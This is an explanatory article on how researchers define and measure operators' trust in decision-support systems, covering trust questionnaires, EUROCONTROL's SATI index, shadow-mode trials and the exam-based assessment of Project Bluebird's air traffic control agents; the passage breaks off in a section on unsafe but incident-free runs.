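# Measuring operators' trust in decision-support systems: observation, workload and calibration

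## What does it mean to trust a decision-support system?

A decision-support system detects problems, predicts events or recommends actions while a trained person, the operator, remains responsible for the outcome. Air traffic controllers, railway signallers, pilots, clinicians and the engineers who run power grids all use such systems. An operator's trust in a system is the attitude that it will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the system's errors could harm them. Researchers have studied this trust since the 1970s, mostly because operators don't benefit from a good system if they ignore it, and following a faulty one without checking it can lead to an accident.

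People use "trust" even more loosely in everyday speech. "The controllers trust it" can mean that the system is good, that the controllers think it is good, that they feel comfortable with it, or that they do what it recommends. These are four different claims, and a single example is enough to show the difference.

An air traffic controller in charge of one sector must keep all aircraft in that block of airspace a minimum distance apart. A decision-support tool could project their paths, warn her when two aircraft look likely to come too close, and suggest a resolution, such as having the climbing aircraft level off below the other. UK controllers already use tools that give these warnings, as Procter and Rouncefield describe in *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study for which they watched controllers in two operations rooms and talked with twelve of them. Tools that suggest resolutions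 are still a prospect. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) lists such suggestions among the likely uses of AI agents, with the controller accepting or rejecting each one.

### Four things under one word

Trustworthiness is how far a tool deserves trust, given what it can do in the conditions of use. Perceived trustworthiness is the controller's judgement of this. Trust is her attitude towards the tool, and reliance is her behaviour in acting on its output or leaving a task to it. Following a particular warning or suggestion is usually called compliance. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, traces the distinction between trustworthiness as a property and trust as an attitude to philosophy and psychology. It adds that both depend on the task and the situation.

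If a software update introduces a fault on Monday night, the tool is less trustworthy on Tuesday morning, but the controller's judgement, attitude and habits stay the same until a mistake shows up.

People's perceptions of a tool's trustworthiness can also change while the tool stays the same. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, point out that one person may judge a system by first-hand experience and another by a certificate, and so reach different verdicts on identical software. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. A new judgement also need not change how someone feels about the tool or uses it. A controller who learns that it misses slightly more conflicts than she had thought may feel just as comfortable with it and use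 it as before.

Perceived trustworthiness and trust are the closest of these concepts, and *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) uses "perceived trustworthiness" as another name for trust in the sense of an attitude. There is still a case for separating them. After a frightening near miss, a controller may accept that the tool's error rate hasn't changed and still feel wary of it. Her attitude has then changed even though her estimate of the tool's reliability hasn't. She may also keep accepting its suggestions if the traffic leaves her little choice.

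An operator's reliance on a system can easily differ from her trust in it. She may trust the system but not have time to switch it on, find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or be confident enough in her own skill not to bother. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. In air traffic control, UK controllers are trained never to rely solely on their tools when making a decision, so a controller who checks a suggestion against other information may doubt it or may simply be doing her job properly.

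### What trust rests on

The definition of trust given above follows Lee and See's *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review that remains the usual starting point for the field. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or an automated system, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. Trust requires both conditions. The controller would have no need to trust the conflict tool if it could never be wrong, or if its mistakes harmed nobody.

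Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an air traffic controller who believes that a tool catches most conflicts is well disposed towards it and intends to act on its next warning. But when the warning comes, a pilot calls with an emergency and she never gets to it. An observer who looked only at her behaviour would record that she ignored the warning.

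The beliefs come from three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the system does now and has done in the past, such as how often its warnings have turned out to be real. *Process* is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. UK conflict detection works from the clearances controllers have issued to pilots, so a controller who knows this can guess that the tool will do badly when an aircraft is not following its clearance. *Purpose* is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it for that. A tool designed for high-altitude cruising traffic deserves less trust when it is used for aircraft descending towards an airport, however good its record elsewhere.

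An operator's trust can start from any of these bases. One early theory held that trust in automation grows in stages, beginning with experience of the system's behaviour and ending with something like faith. A later experiment found the reverse order among participants who had read a description of what the automation was for. Their trust began as faith in that purpose. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available. That seems right for a control room, where a new tool arrives with a training course and no track record. They also report that trust with several bases tends to be robust, while trust with only one can be fragile. For example, a controller who trusts a tool only because it has been right so far has little reason to keep trusting it after its first error.

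In the other standard account, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) sought to explain why one member of an organisation trusts another. They named three qualities that the truster looks for in the other party. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The truster's perceptions of these qualities combine with their general propensity to trust to produce trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party. The truster acts if this willingness is greater than the risk they see in the situation. The outcome then changes their view of the other party's qualities, and the cycle starts again.

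Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust may not apply to software, because it covers only parties whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. On a strict reading, a conflict detector is more like the weather than like a colleague. Lee and See answer that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers, and they match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. The first match fits well, but the other two are looser. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, say that this part of the model transfers least cleanly from people to machines. A controller who wonders about a tool's "benevolence" is presumably wondering about the people behind it, and whether management bought it to help her or to operate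 with fewer controllers.

The two accounts also disagree about what trust is. Lee and See treat it as an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues treat it as a willingness, which is closer to an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile them by proposing that a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk to arrive at trust as an intention. In their example, a driver says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but then stays on her usual road. She may still be sincere, because her answer expressed the attitude and her driving expressed the intention.

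Both accounts agree that trust depends on what the tool is being trusted to do, which is easy to overlook when a study reduces trust to one number. Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". The controller may trust the tool's warnings but not its suggestions, or trust both except in thunderstorms. One of the UK controllers gave a similar account, saying that in their experience 90% of what the tool did was "spot on", and the rest called for caution because "I've been caught out here before". Procter and Rouncefield call such patterns the contours of trust.

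### Disposition, situation and experience

Trust also varies with the person and the moment. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used division of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is an operator's stable tendency to trust automation in general, even before encountering a particular system. Situational trust is trust in a given system in one situation at one time. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows of the system, at first from manuals and hearsay and later from using it. A controller might be sceptical of automation by temperament, have learned to trust the conflict tool over two years, and hardly trust it this afternoon because a storm has closed half of her sector.

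People who are disposed to trust automation are not necessarily careless with it. In one condition of an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. The experimenters had expected the opposite. Lee and See tentatively suggest that this is because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

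Learned trust can settle quickly. Walker and colleagues describe a road study in which fifteen drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, for the first time. They drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and had levelled off by the fifth, but they may not have known the system well by then. Walker and colleagues argue that experience is better measured by the number of different situations a driver has met than by hours or kilometres. The drivers tended to forget limitations that they had read about but never met on the road. By the same reasoning, a controller who has used a tool for a thousand night shifts, all of them quiet, is still a novice at using it in a storm.

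The last two layers overlap. Situational trust draws on past experience, and learned trust builds up from particular situations. Walker and colleagues complain that researchers use the terms interchangeably. They prefer to separate the expectations people bring to a system from the adjustments they make while using it. The older terms still help prevent the common mistake of taking a low rating on a bad afternoon as a sign that the operator has lost faith in the system.

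### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See, who use the older terms misuse and disuse, give examples of both. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the equipment could have provided. Under-reliance seldom makes the news, which is one reason to suspect that people underestimate the harm it does.

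Suppose the conflict tool is right 98 times in 100, and the controller could not have told the two wrong suggestions from the rest in the time she had. If we judge reliance case by case in this way, she has by definition over-relied on the tool when she follows one of those two, yet it is hard to say what she should have done differently. Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong outcome. So as well as counting the wrong suggestions an operator accepted, we need to know whether the operator had any means of catching them.

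Operators can rely on a system too much or too little, and trust, the attitude behind reliance, can also be too high or too low. Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the system's actual capability. It is a better goal than higher trust, since raising trust in a poor system makes matters worse. However, good calibration does not guarantee good reliance. An air traffic controller who knows the tool's weaknesses may still accept a bad suggestion when six aircraft call her at once.

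### Why researchers have to infer trust

Trust is an attitude, and Kohn and colleagues describe it as a latent variable, which researchers can only infer from things they can record. They found thirty different measures of it in use. These measures use ratings, behaviour or bodily signals, and each type is also affected by something other than trust.

Ratings are the most direct measure because researchers ask people about their trust. But people have limited insight into their own attitudes, and many questionnaires mix items about trust with items about how reliable or understandable the system seems, which measure perceived trustworthiness. Behavioural measures don't depend on introspection, but behaviour is also affected by other factors, such as time pressure, self-confidence and rules. Mayer and colleagues proposed treating monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking the risk that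 trust would lead to. Controllers are trained to check, so their monitoring would partly reflect that training. Bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance can be measured without asking questions, but Kohn and colleagues link both to perceived risk as well as to trust. A controller whose pulse quickens as she accepts a suggestion may doubt the tool, or she may be reacting to two aircraft on converging paths.

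Much of the evidence comes from observation, which can mean two things here. An operator may observe the system in order to judge it, or a researcher may observe the operator, as Procter and Rouncefield did in the two operations rooms. Either can happen without the other. For example, a controller can watch the conflict tool for a month with no researcher present.

Workload is the mental demand that a task places on an operator relative to the operator's capacity. It differs from trust, but its effects are easily mistaken for trust. A controller who accepts every suggestion during the evening rush may trust the tool completely, or she may have no attention left to question it.

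## What do trust questionnaires measure?

The most direct way to find out how far a controller trusts her conflict tool is to ask her. But the researcher who writes the question and the controller who answers it may understand "trust" differently without either of them noticing. Researchers try to guard against this by asking several related questions and checking whether people's answers are consistent.

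### How researchers build a scale

A trust scale is a list of questions or statements, called items, that people rate, often from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Its designers first collect more items than they need from theory, older questionnaires and interviews. Experts check that the items cover the whole concept of trust and nothing else. Then a large group of people rates the items, and the designers look for patterns in the answers.

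Designers look for patterns in the answers with factor analysis. Suppose controllers who call the conflict tool dependable also tend to call it accurate, while their answers to "I understand how it works" vary independently. Two underlying variables, or factors, would then account for the answers. Each item has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the two are related, and designers usually drop items with weak loadings. In an exploratory analysis they use the answers to decide how many factors there are, whereas in a confirmatory analysis they fix the structure beforehand and test whether new answers fit it. In both cases the designers name the factors themselves, so the label "trust" is an interpretation.

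Internal consistency is the degree to which items that are meant to measure the same thing get similar answers. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with similar spread and an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A long scale can look consistent simply because it is long. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, a twelve-item scale has an alpha of 0.84, but a three-item scale has an alpha of only 0.56. In their meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) look for an alpha of at least 0.7 in a new scale and 0.8 in an established one. They treat values above 0.95 as a warning that the items repeat each other.

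A consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing. Ten questions about how pleasant the tool's display looks would have a high alpha but would not measure trust. Validity is how well a scale measures what its designers intended, and no single number is enough to establish it. Scores on a valid trust scale should rise when the system improves, correlate with scores on related scales, correlate less with different things such as mood, and predict something outside the questionnaire.

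### The main instruments

The shortest instruments come from experiments on simulated industrial plants in the 1990s. John Lee and Neville Moray first used one item each for a system's predictability, its dependability, and operators' faith and trust in it. The first two ratings closely followed the trust rating, which may be why many later researchers kept only the trust item. In 1994 Lee and Moray paired a trust question ("How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?") with a rating of the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. Both ratings matter because an operator with modest trust in a pump controller may still use it if she has even less confidence in her manual control. Muir and Moray used a 100-point trust rating and a second item on how sure people were of that rating. Kohn and colleagues note that many later users dropped the second item.

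Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular longer scale in 2000. They had people judge how closely various words were related to trust, grouped the words by similarity, and turned the groups into twelve statements. Five are negative (the first is "The system is deceptive") and seven are positive. To get a single score, researchers reverse the negative ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve. About a fifth of the 173 experiments that Razin and Feigh reviewed used this scale.

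Körber's more recent Trust in Automation questionnaire has nineteen items. Some cover the system's reliability and how easy it is to understand, and others cover its developers, automation in general, and the user's familiarity with similar systems. Researchers can score each of these topics separately or average all the items.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that defence researchers had until recently learned about trust only by observing whether people relied on a system. TOAST's developers also wanted to avoid items that treat software as if it had intentions, because such items had annoyed operators.

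The table sorts the items by what they are about. The division follows their wording, and a few could go either way.

| Scale | Items | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray (first version) | 4 | 2: predictability, dependability | 2: faith, trust | Often the trust item alone |
| Muir and Moray | 2 | None | 1: overall trust | The trust rating |
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | 7, such as "The system is reliable" | 4, such as "I am wary of the system" | Mean of all items, or separate trust and distrust scores |
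| Körber | 19 | 12, such as "The system works reliably" | 2: "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system" | Mean of all items, or a score for each part |
| TOAST | 9 | 9: five on performance, four on understanding | None | A score for each part |

Most items in the longer scales are about perceived trustworthiness. This is useful to a designer who wants to know what to fix, but it is a problem when a researcher averages all the items and calls the result trust. The controller who still feels wary after a near miss, although she accepts that the tool's error rate hasn't changed, might give high ratings to the Jian scale's statements about the system and low ones to those about her own attitude. Her average would look like mild contentment. Questionnaires still commonly mix the two kinds of item. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) sorted 263 items from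 63 recent studies into four categories. Three were qualities of the system (performance, benevolence and integrity), and the fourth was overall trust.

### How EUROCONTROL built a trust index for controllers

None of these scales began in air traffic control. Around 2000 EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, was planning tools to detect conflicts and help controllers resolve them. In a literature review for EUROCONTROL's SHAPE project, *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) argued that such tools made trust more important, because it was potentially harder to gain and easier to lose. The same team then developed a questionnaire, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI). The companion volume, *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems: Measures* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003), gives an unusually frank account of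 the questionnaire's development.

SATI was for real-time simulations, in which controllers handle simulated traffic at normal speed using proposed tools. EUROCONTROL wanted a quick, unobtrusive form that would still help project leaders see why trust was high or low. Each morning the controllers marked their overall trust in the system on a line from 0% to 100%. At the end of the day they marked it again and rated a tool from −5 to +5 on seven qualities: reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness. They also ranked the qualities by importance, and gave separate trust ratings to the tool, the simulation, their colleagues, the pilots and themselves.

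The first trial took place in November 2000 during a simulation of the airspace around Reims. Two Irish and two Romanian controllers completed the form over three days. They could fill in every part but had trouble rating the importance of the seven qualities, and they saw no difference between "accuracy" and "reliability". The team revised the form and tried it again in December with twenty Scandinavian and German controllers, who worked without a conflict-detection tool on the first day and with one on the second. Technical faults had affected the simulation the week before, and trust was low from the start.

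Goillau and colleagues took the low scores as a sign that SATI was sensitive to poor reliability. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because there was no properly working simulation to compare with. It was also hard to tell whether controllers were rating the tool or the faulty simulation around it. Controllers pointed out that a whole system would be rated only as highly as its least trusted part, and asked for a separate form for each tool.

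The twenty controllers completed the form, but their main complaint was about the word "trust". They said that they either trusted a tool or did not, and that a "57% trust level" meant nothing. They could, however, have more or less *confidence* in a tool, and they had answered the trust questions as if they were about confidence. The team wrote a supplement on this and gave it out on the third day. Of the controllers, 78% agreed that they either trusted or did not trust air traffic control automation, and 78% also agreed that they had various degrees of confidence in it. Asked about a minimum level of trust for using automation, 56% agreed that there was one and put it between 99.95% and 100% reliability. The rest could not name a level. The acceptable failure rates they gave were "never" or "once per year".

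Moray, who advised on the work, suggested also asking controllers how many failures they had experienced in the past month, to see whether such standards came from experience or wishful thinking. This is a good suggestion because a controller who demands no more than one failure a year may be working happily with equipment that fails every week.

Two retired UK controllers then went through the form item by item and found it too complicated. They wanted to drop the question about faith, by which Muir meant the belief that a machine will handle situations it has not yet encountered. They thought air traffic control had no place for faith in the unknown. They considered it unfair to ask people to rate their trust in colleagues, and doubted that many would answer truthfully. They also wanted the team to add a question about whether the tool made the task easier.

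The proposed final version of SATI has a yes-or-no question about trust, a confidence scale from 0% to 100%, and a separate sheet for each tool. Usefulness and ease of use replaced faith, familiarity and robustness. The version kept an open question that controllers said they would ask one another: "Would you work live traffic with the tools?" Nobody had tested this version when EUROCONTROL published it, and the team had not been able to compare SATI scores with objective measures such as traffic throughput. Razin and Feigh later found SATI in only one of the experiments they reviewed (0.6%).

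### Is trust a matter of degree?

The controllers saw trust as all or nothing, which contradicted the research that SATI grew out of. Muir and Moray had concluded from their plant simulations that trust can take any level between none and total. Goillau and colleagues suggested that findings from industrial process control might not carry over to controllers, who work under different pressures. One controller explained that after an accident "a judge would ask why we used and relied on a tool" that they didn't trust, which gives controllers a good reason to treat trust as all or nothing.

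Much of the disagreement is about words, though. Goillau and colleagues noticed that what researchers call trust is what the controllers called confidence, and both groups think it comes in degrees. What the controllers called trust was closer to a decision to accept the tool into their work. They said they would not use a tool they didn't trust, and would use one they did trust only if their confidence in it was high enough for the situation. They also admitted to monitoring some systems and colleagues more closely than others, which is hard to reconcile with trust being all or nothing.

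Moray offered a way to reconcile the two views using fuzzy sets, in which membership comes in degrees. For example, a tool might have a membership of 0.7 in the set of tools that a controller trusts. Such a measure can behave like a switch past a threshold, even though the variables behind it change smoothly. A controller's confidence could then fall for months without any visible effect, until one more error took it below the threshold and she stopped using the tool.

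This seems broadly right, but a threshold on overall reliability would ignore the kind of error a tool makes, which can matter more than the number of errors. The controllers said they would forgive a tool that missed a complicated conflict, but would stop trusting one that missed a single head-on conflict.

It is better to ask both questions, because averages alone can mislead. If eleven controllers have 95% confidence in a tool and nine have 10%, the mean is 57%, although nobody is near that figure. A yes-or-no question would show that the controllers are divided. Translation is another difficulty. Goillau and colleagues warn that some European languages don't separate trust from confidence, and wonder whether the French *confiance* matches either word.

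### How well do the scales stand up to testing?

The Jian scale has had the most scrutiny because so many people use it. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that ratings on the original scale skew positive, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. A constant upward bias does little harm when a researcher compares two versions of a tool on the same scale, but it matters more when someone takes an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that controllers trust a tool, or compares that figure with the tool's reliability.

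A second problem is whether the twelve items should produce a single score. Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust ratings, and treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this online with 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed badly, with either the chatbot claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000 or the car appearing not to slow down for a pedestrian. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the ratings clearly better than a one-factor model, but still missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the five negative items and the seven positive items separately.

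People may really be able to trust and distrust a system at the same time. A controller, for example, might value a tool's warnings but be suspicious of its suggestions. But people also often respond differently to negative wording, whatever the subject, and this alone can produce a second factor. Razin and Feigh advise caution with any factor that merely separates negative items from positive ones. Scharowski and colleagues found that positive feelings were moderately related to trust but only weakly related to distrust, which supports a real difference but doesn't prove it. Researchers can report two scores without losing anything, since anyone who wants a single score can still calculate it.

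The scale at least responds to large differences between systems. In the same experiment, the chatbot's average trust score was 4.57 out of 7 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it made absurd mistakes. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports similar sensitivity among people who read short descriptions of better and worse systems. Neither study shows that the scale can distinguish a conflict tool that is right 98% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, and neither tested trained operators using a system at work.

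Researchers also tend to alter validated scales. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even a small change in terms can affect how people judge a technology, and few researchers test the altered version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that changing a validated survey's components can easily undermine it. Yet some changes are unavoidable. The SATI controllers wanted questions about a named tool, and they were probably right. It is sensible to report such changes and check the new version.

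Some scales had weak support when they were published. In the HRI Scale Database, hosted by George Mason University, experts check questionnaires for human-robot interaction research against thirteen guidelines. The Jian scale scores 46%. Jian and colleagues did not define trust, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the final statements, since the people in their study had rated single words. Körber's scale, listed as *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, scores 62%. Körber defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions, but the reviewers judged that the items do not capture this. None of the nineteen items is about accepting vulnerability. The percentages reflect how well the designers documented their work, and later studies have filled some of the gaps, such as the missing reliability figures for the Jian scale.

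Razin and Feigh identified 62 different trust questionnaires. For 24% of them they found no analysis of reliability or validity, and for another 24% only Cronbach's alpha. In a third of the experiments, the researchers used a questionnaire they had put together themselves. Two studies can therefore use "trust" to mean quite different things, or use different names for the same thing.

Razin and Feigh nevertheless argue that the field is converging on a shared model of trust, because when they compared the better-validated questionnaires item by item, they could group the many constructs into ten common factors. This is some evidence of convergence, but some of the agreement may come from copying, since researchers who write their own questionnaires often borrow items, and even whole factors, from existing ones. Razin and Feigh also concede that there is no sharp line between trust and the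 things that lead to it, though this is the distinction a study of operators' trust most needs.

### Why ask at all?

Despite their faults, questionnaires have some advantages over recording what operators do. A rating takes seconds to collect, needs no special equipment, and can be used with almost any system, so a railway and a control centre could compare their results if they used the same items. Ratings also reveal the reasons for operators' behaviour. In EUROCONTROL's December simulation, some controllers left the conflict-detection tool alone because they doubted its reliability, and others because it didn't help them. A computer log would not have distinguished the two groups, although the first needed a more reliable tool and the second needed a more useful one, or none.

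Even a clear answer needs interpretation. Moray pointed out that a low SATI score might mean that the tool is poor, or that controllers have not had enough training to see that it is good. A score can also help a designer even if it doesn't show whether ratings predict what operators will do.

### When to ask

Trust questionnaires measure different things depending on whether operators answer them before, during or after using a system. Ratings given beforehand capture a person's general tendency to trust automation and what their training has led them to expect. SATI's morning rating gave each controller a baseline, so researchers could tell whether a score had been low all day or had dropped by the evening.

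Ratings given after the work don't disturb it, but they depend on memory. A controller whose trust fell sharply at two o'clock and recovered by four may give the same rating at the end of her shift as a colleague whose trust stayed the same throughout. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did a memory test with the help of an automated aid and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. The repeated ratings showed that people adjusted their trust partly according to the outcome of each trial, which a single rating at the end could not have shown.

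Kohn and colleagues note that stopping people during a task to answer questions can change the task and make their performance worse. In a simulation, a controller who looks away to rate the Jian scale's twelve statements may lose track of the traffic, and her next rating may then reflect the interruption as much as the tool. With live traffic, stopping her would be unsafe. Researchers therefore usually wait until the end of a session to use the scale.

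Shorter measures take less time. In one method, people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same, which they can do dozens of times in a session. This records only changes, so researchers also need a starting level. A single rating gives a level each time, although Razin and Feigh report that such ratings vary a good deal when people repeat them.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* proposes a three-item version of the Jian scale that keeps only the statements that the system is reliable and that the respondent is confident in it and can trust it. This version distinguished better systems from worse ones about as well as the full scale did. Its alpha was 0.97, which for three items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.92. That is suspiciously high by Razin and Feigh's standard, and it suggests that people gave nearly the same answer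 three times. If so, one item may be enough for a controller who also has traffic to watch.

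## What can operators judge by watching a system they are not using?

An operator's experience with a system limits how informative their trust rating can be, and operators have no experience with a tool before their control room adopts it. The safest way to give them some is passive observation, in which they watch the system perform but do not act on its output. The system's mistakes then harm nobody, and researchers can collect expert opinions long before it is fit for use.

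### What observers see and record

The simplest option is to show operators a replay of traffic that the system has already handled. Researchers can pause a replay, and every observer sees the same events. In a new simulation run, researchers can set up the situations they most want to test, such as a pilot who is slow to climb, but the observers' judgments are then only as reliable as the simulator. In shadow mode, the system runs on live data alongside normal work, and its output does not affect operations. The traffic is real, but researchers can't choose what happens in it, and a quiet week may contain little worth judging.

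Observers may mark each output as acceptable or unacceptable. They may also grade the system on separate skills and write down the incidents behind each grade. In both cases, knowing the outcome can bias their judgment. For example, a controller who has already seen two aircraft pass safely may be too lenient about the suggestion that brought them close together. To limit this bias, researchers can stop a replay at each suggestion and ask for a verdict before showing the outcome.

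Researchers then have to combine the observers' verdicts. An average is easy to calculate, but it can hide a serious fault. On a four-point scale, a tool graded 4, 4 and 1 has the same average as a tool graded 3 three times, although the first may have made an error that would have ended in a collision. Alternatively, one experienced person can read all the observers' reports and weigh the faults, but this takes longer and the result depends heavily on that person's judgement.

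### Shadow mode and silent trials

Air traffic organisations try out many kinds of equipment in shadow mode. Kelly, writing for FlightGlobal, described a test of conflict-detection tools at the area control centre in Malmö, Sweden. A second team of controllers sat at duplicate workstations and shadowed the team handling the traffic. They had the same radar and flight data, and a colleague at another workstation kept the flight data up to date. The second team could use the tools to look for conflicts, but the aircraft followed the first team's instructions.

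In later trials in the same city, twelve Swedish controllers monitored all the live traffic at Ängelholm airport, 100 km away, from a remote tower. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the European research programme on air traffic management, reported that the trials lasted three weeks and covered daylight, dawn, darkness and low visibility. In early feedback on the camera view, the controllers said that the "image is now pretty impressive". Watching is a good way to find out whether a picture is clear enough, but it is less informative about whether a controller would clear an aircraft to land using only that picture.

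*Results from SESAR Exercise at Hamburg Airport* describes a shadow-mode test of something closer to a decision-support system. The tool warns tower controllers when they give an aircraft or vehicle a clearance that contradicts another one, such as permission to cross a runway where an aircraft has permission to land. Eleven controllers took part. The researchers studied whether the tool was usable and whether it detected all the conflicts they had defined, and they logged its reaction time. The controllers had to judge usability, but the researchers could measure reaction time from the log alone.

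Hospitals call the same arrangement a silent trial. For example, a model that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate might run on the records of current patients, while the clinicians treating them do not see its output. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. If no clinician ever sees the predictions, the trial provides evidence about whether the model is trustworthy, but not about how much clinicians trust it. To learn what clinicians think of the model, researchers have to show its output to clinicians who are not treating those patients, or to the treating clinicians after treatment is over.

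Live output can be hard to score because people are already handling the same problems without the tool. Suppose a conflict tool in shadow mode predicts that two aircraft will come too close, but the controller on duty notices this herself and turns one of them away. The prediction was right, but it would count as a false alarm in a simple tally because the event never happened. The same problem arises when a tool predicts that a patient will deteriorate and doctors treat the patient in time. Expert observers can help by judging whether a warning was reasonable when it appeared.

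Recommendations are even harder to check. If the tool recommends turning an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, live data cannot show where the left turn would have led, so researchers need a simulation to find out.

### How Project Bluebird examines its agents

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. Its researchers are building AI agents that choose and issue every instruction to simulated air traffic. This goes further than decision support, but Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the researchers see decision support as a more realistic use in the medium term.

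The agents work in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) explain that it draws on records of more than 20 million flights and can also take in live data. Climb rates, speeds and pilots' response times vary as they do in real traffic, so the same instruction does not always produce the same flight path. The researchers argue that qualified people have to watch the agents at work because automated tests alone can't capture the judgements of trained controllers.

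*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the instructors do this. The procedure, Machine Basic Training, adapts the five-month course that NATS gives new trainee controllers. Trainees practise on about thirty simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take exams on exercises they have not seen. The agents have access to the same practice exercises, and the researchers hold back the exams. Over fifteen workshops, controllers and instructors decided to keep the parts of the course on safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and to leave out radio communication and human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. They also simplified coordination by fixing in advance the height at which each aircraft should leave the sector.

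In the exam, an agent controls Medway for three thirty-minute runs while an instructor watches. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. "Mostly" allows for minor errors, while "partly" means significant errors and cause for concern. A certified assessor then uses all three reports to decide whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. Small, isolated errors are unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of them may.

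Carvell and colleagues tested two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers based on training materials, interviews with experts and discussions with instructors. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe and efficient paths. Both took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after its developers revised it.

| Competency | What it covers | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
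|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping aircraft apart, and making sure they will stay apart | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Timely and accurate instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Anticipating traffic and preparing for it | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

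Both agents therefore failed, and Hawk failed twice, although it came close to passing the second time. They were held to the standard for trainees who are taking their first simulator exams and have years of training ahead of them.

The written reasons were more useful to the developers than the grades. In January the assessor noted three cases in which Hawk failed to get an aircraft to its agreed exit level, and found that Hawk's short-term plans did not always take the wider picture into account. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk would give exit levels more priority, detect conflicts sooner and move aircraft into position early. In August every aircraft left at its agreed level, and the assessor commented on the forward planning. If an exam reuses exercises that developers have already read a detailed report on, part of any improvement may be specific to those exercises.

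### How can a run without an incident be unsafe?

Aircraft in Medway must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Neither agent broke this rule in the runs on which the assessor's safety comments are based. Falcon still received an unsatisfactory grade because there were "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". The comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

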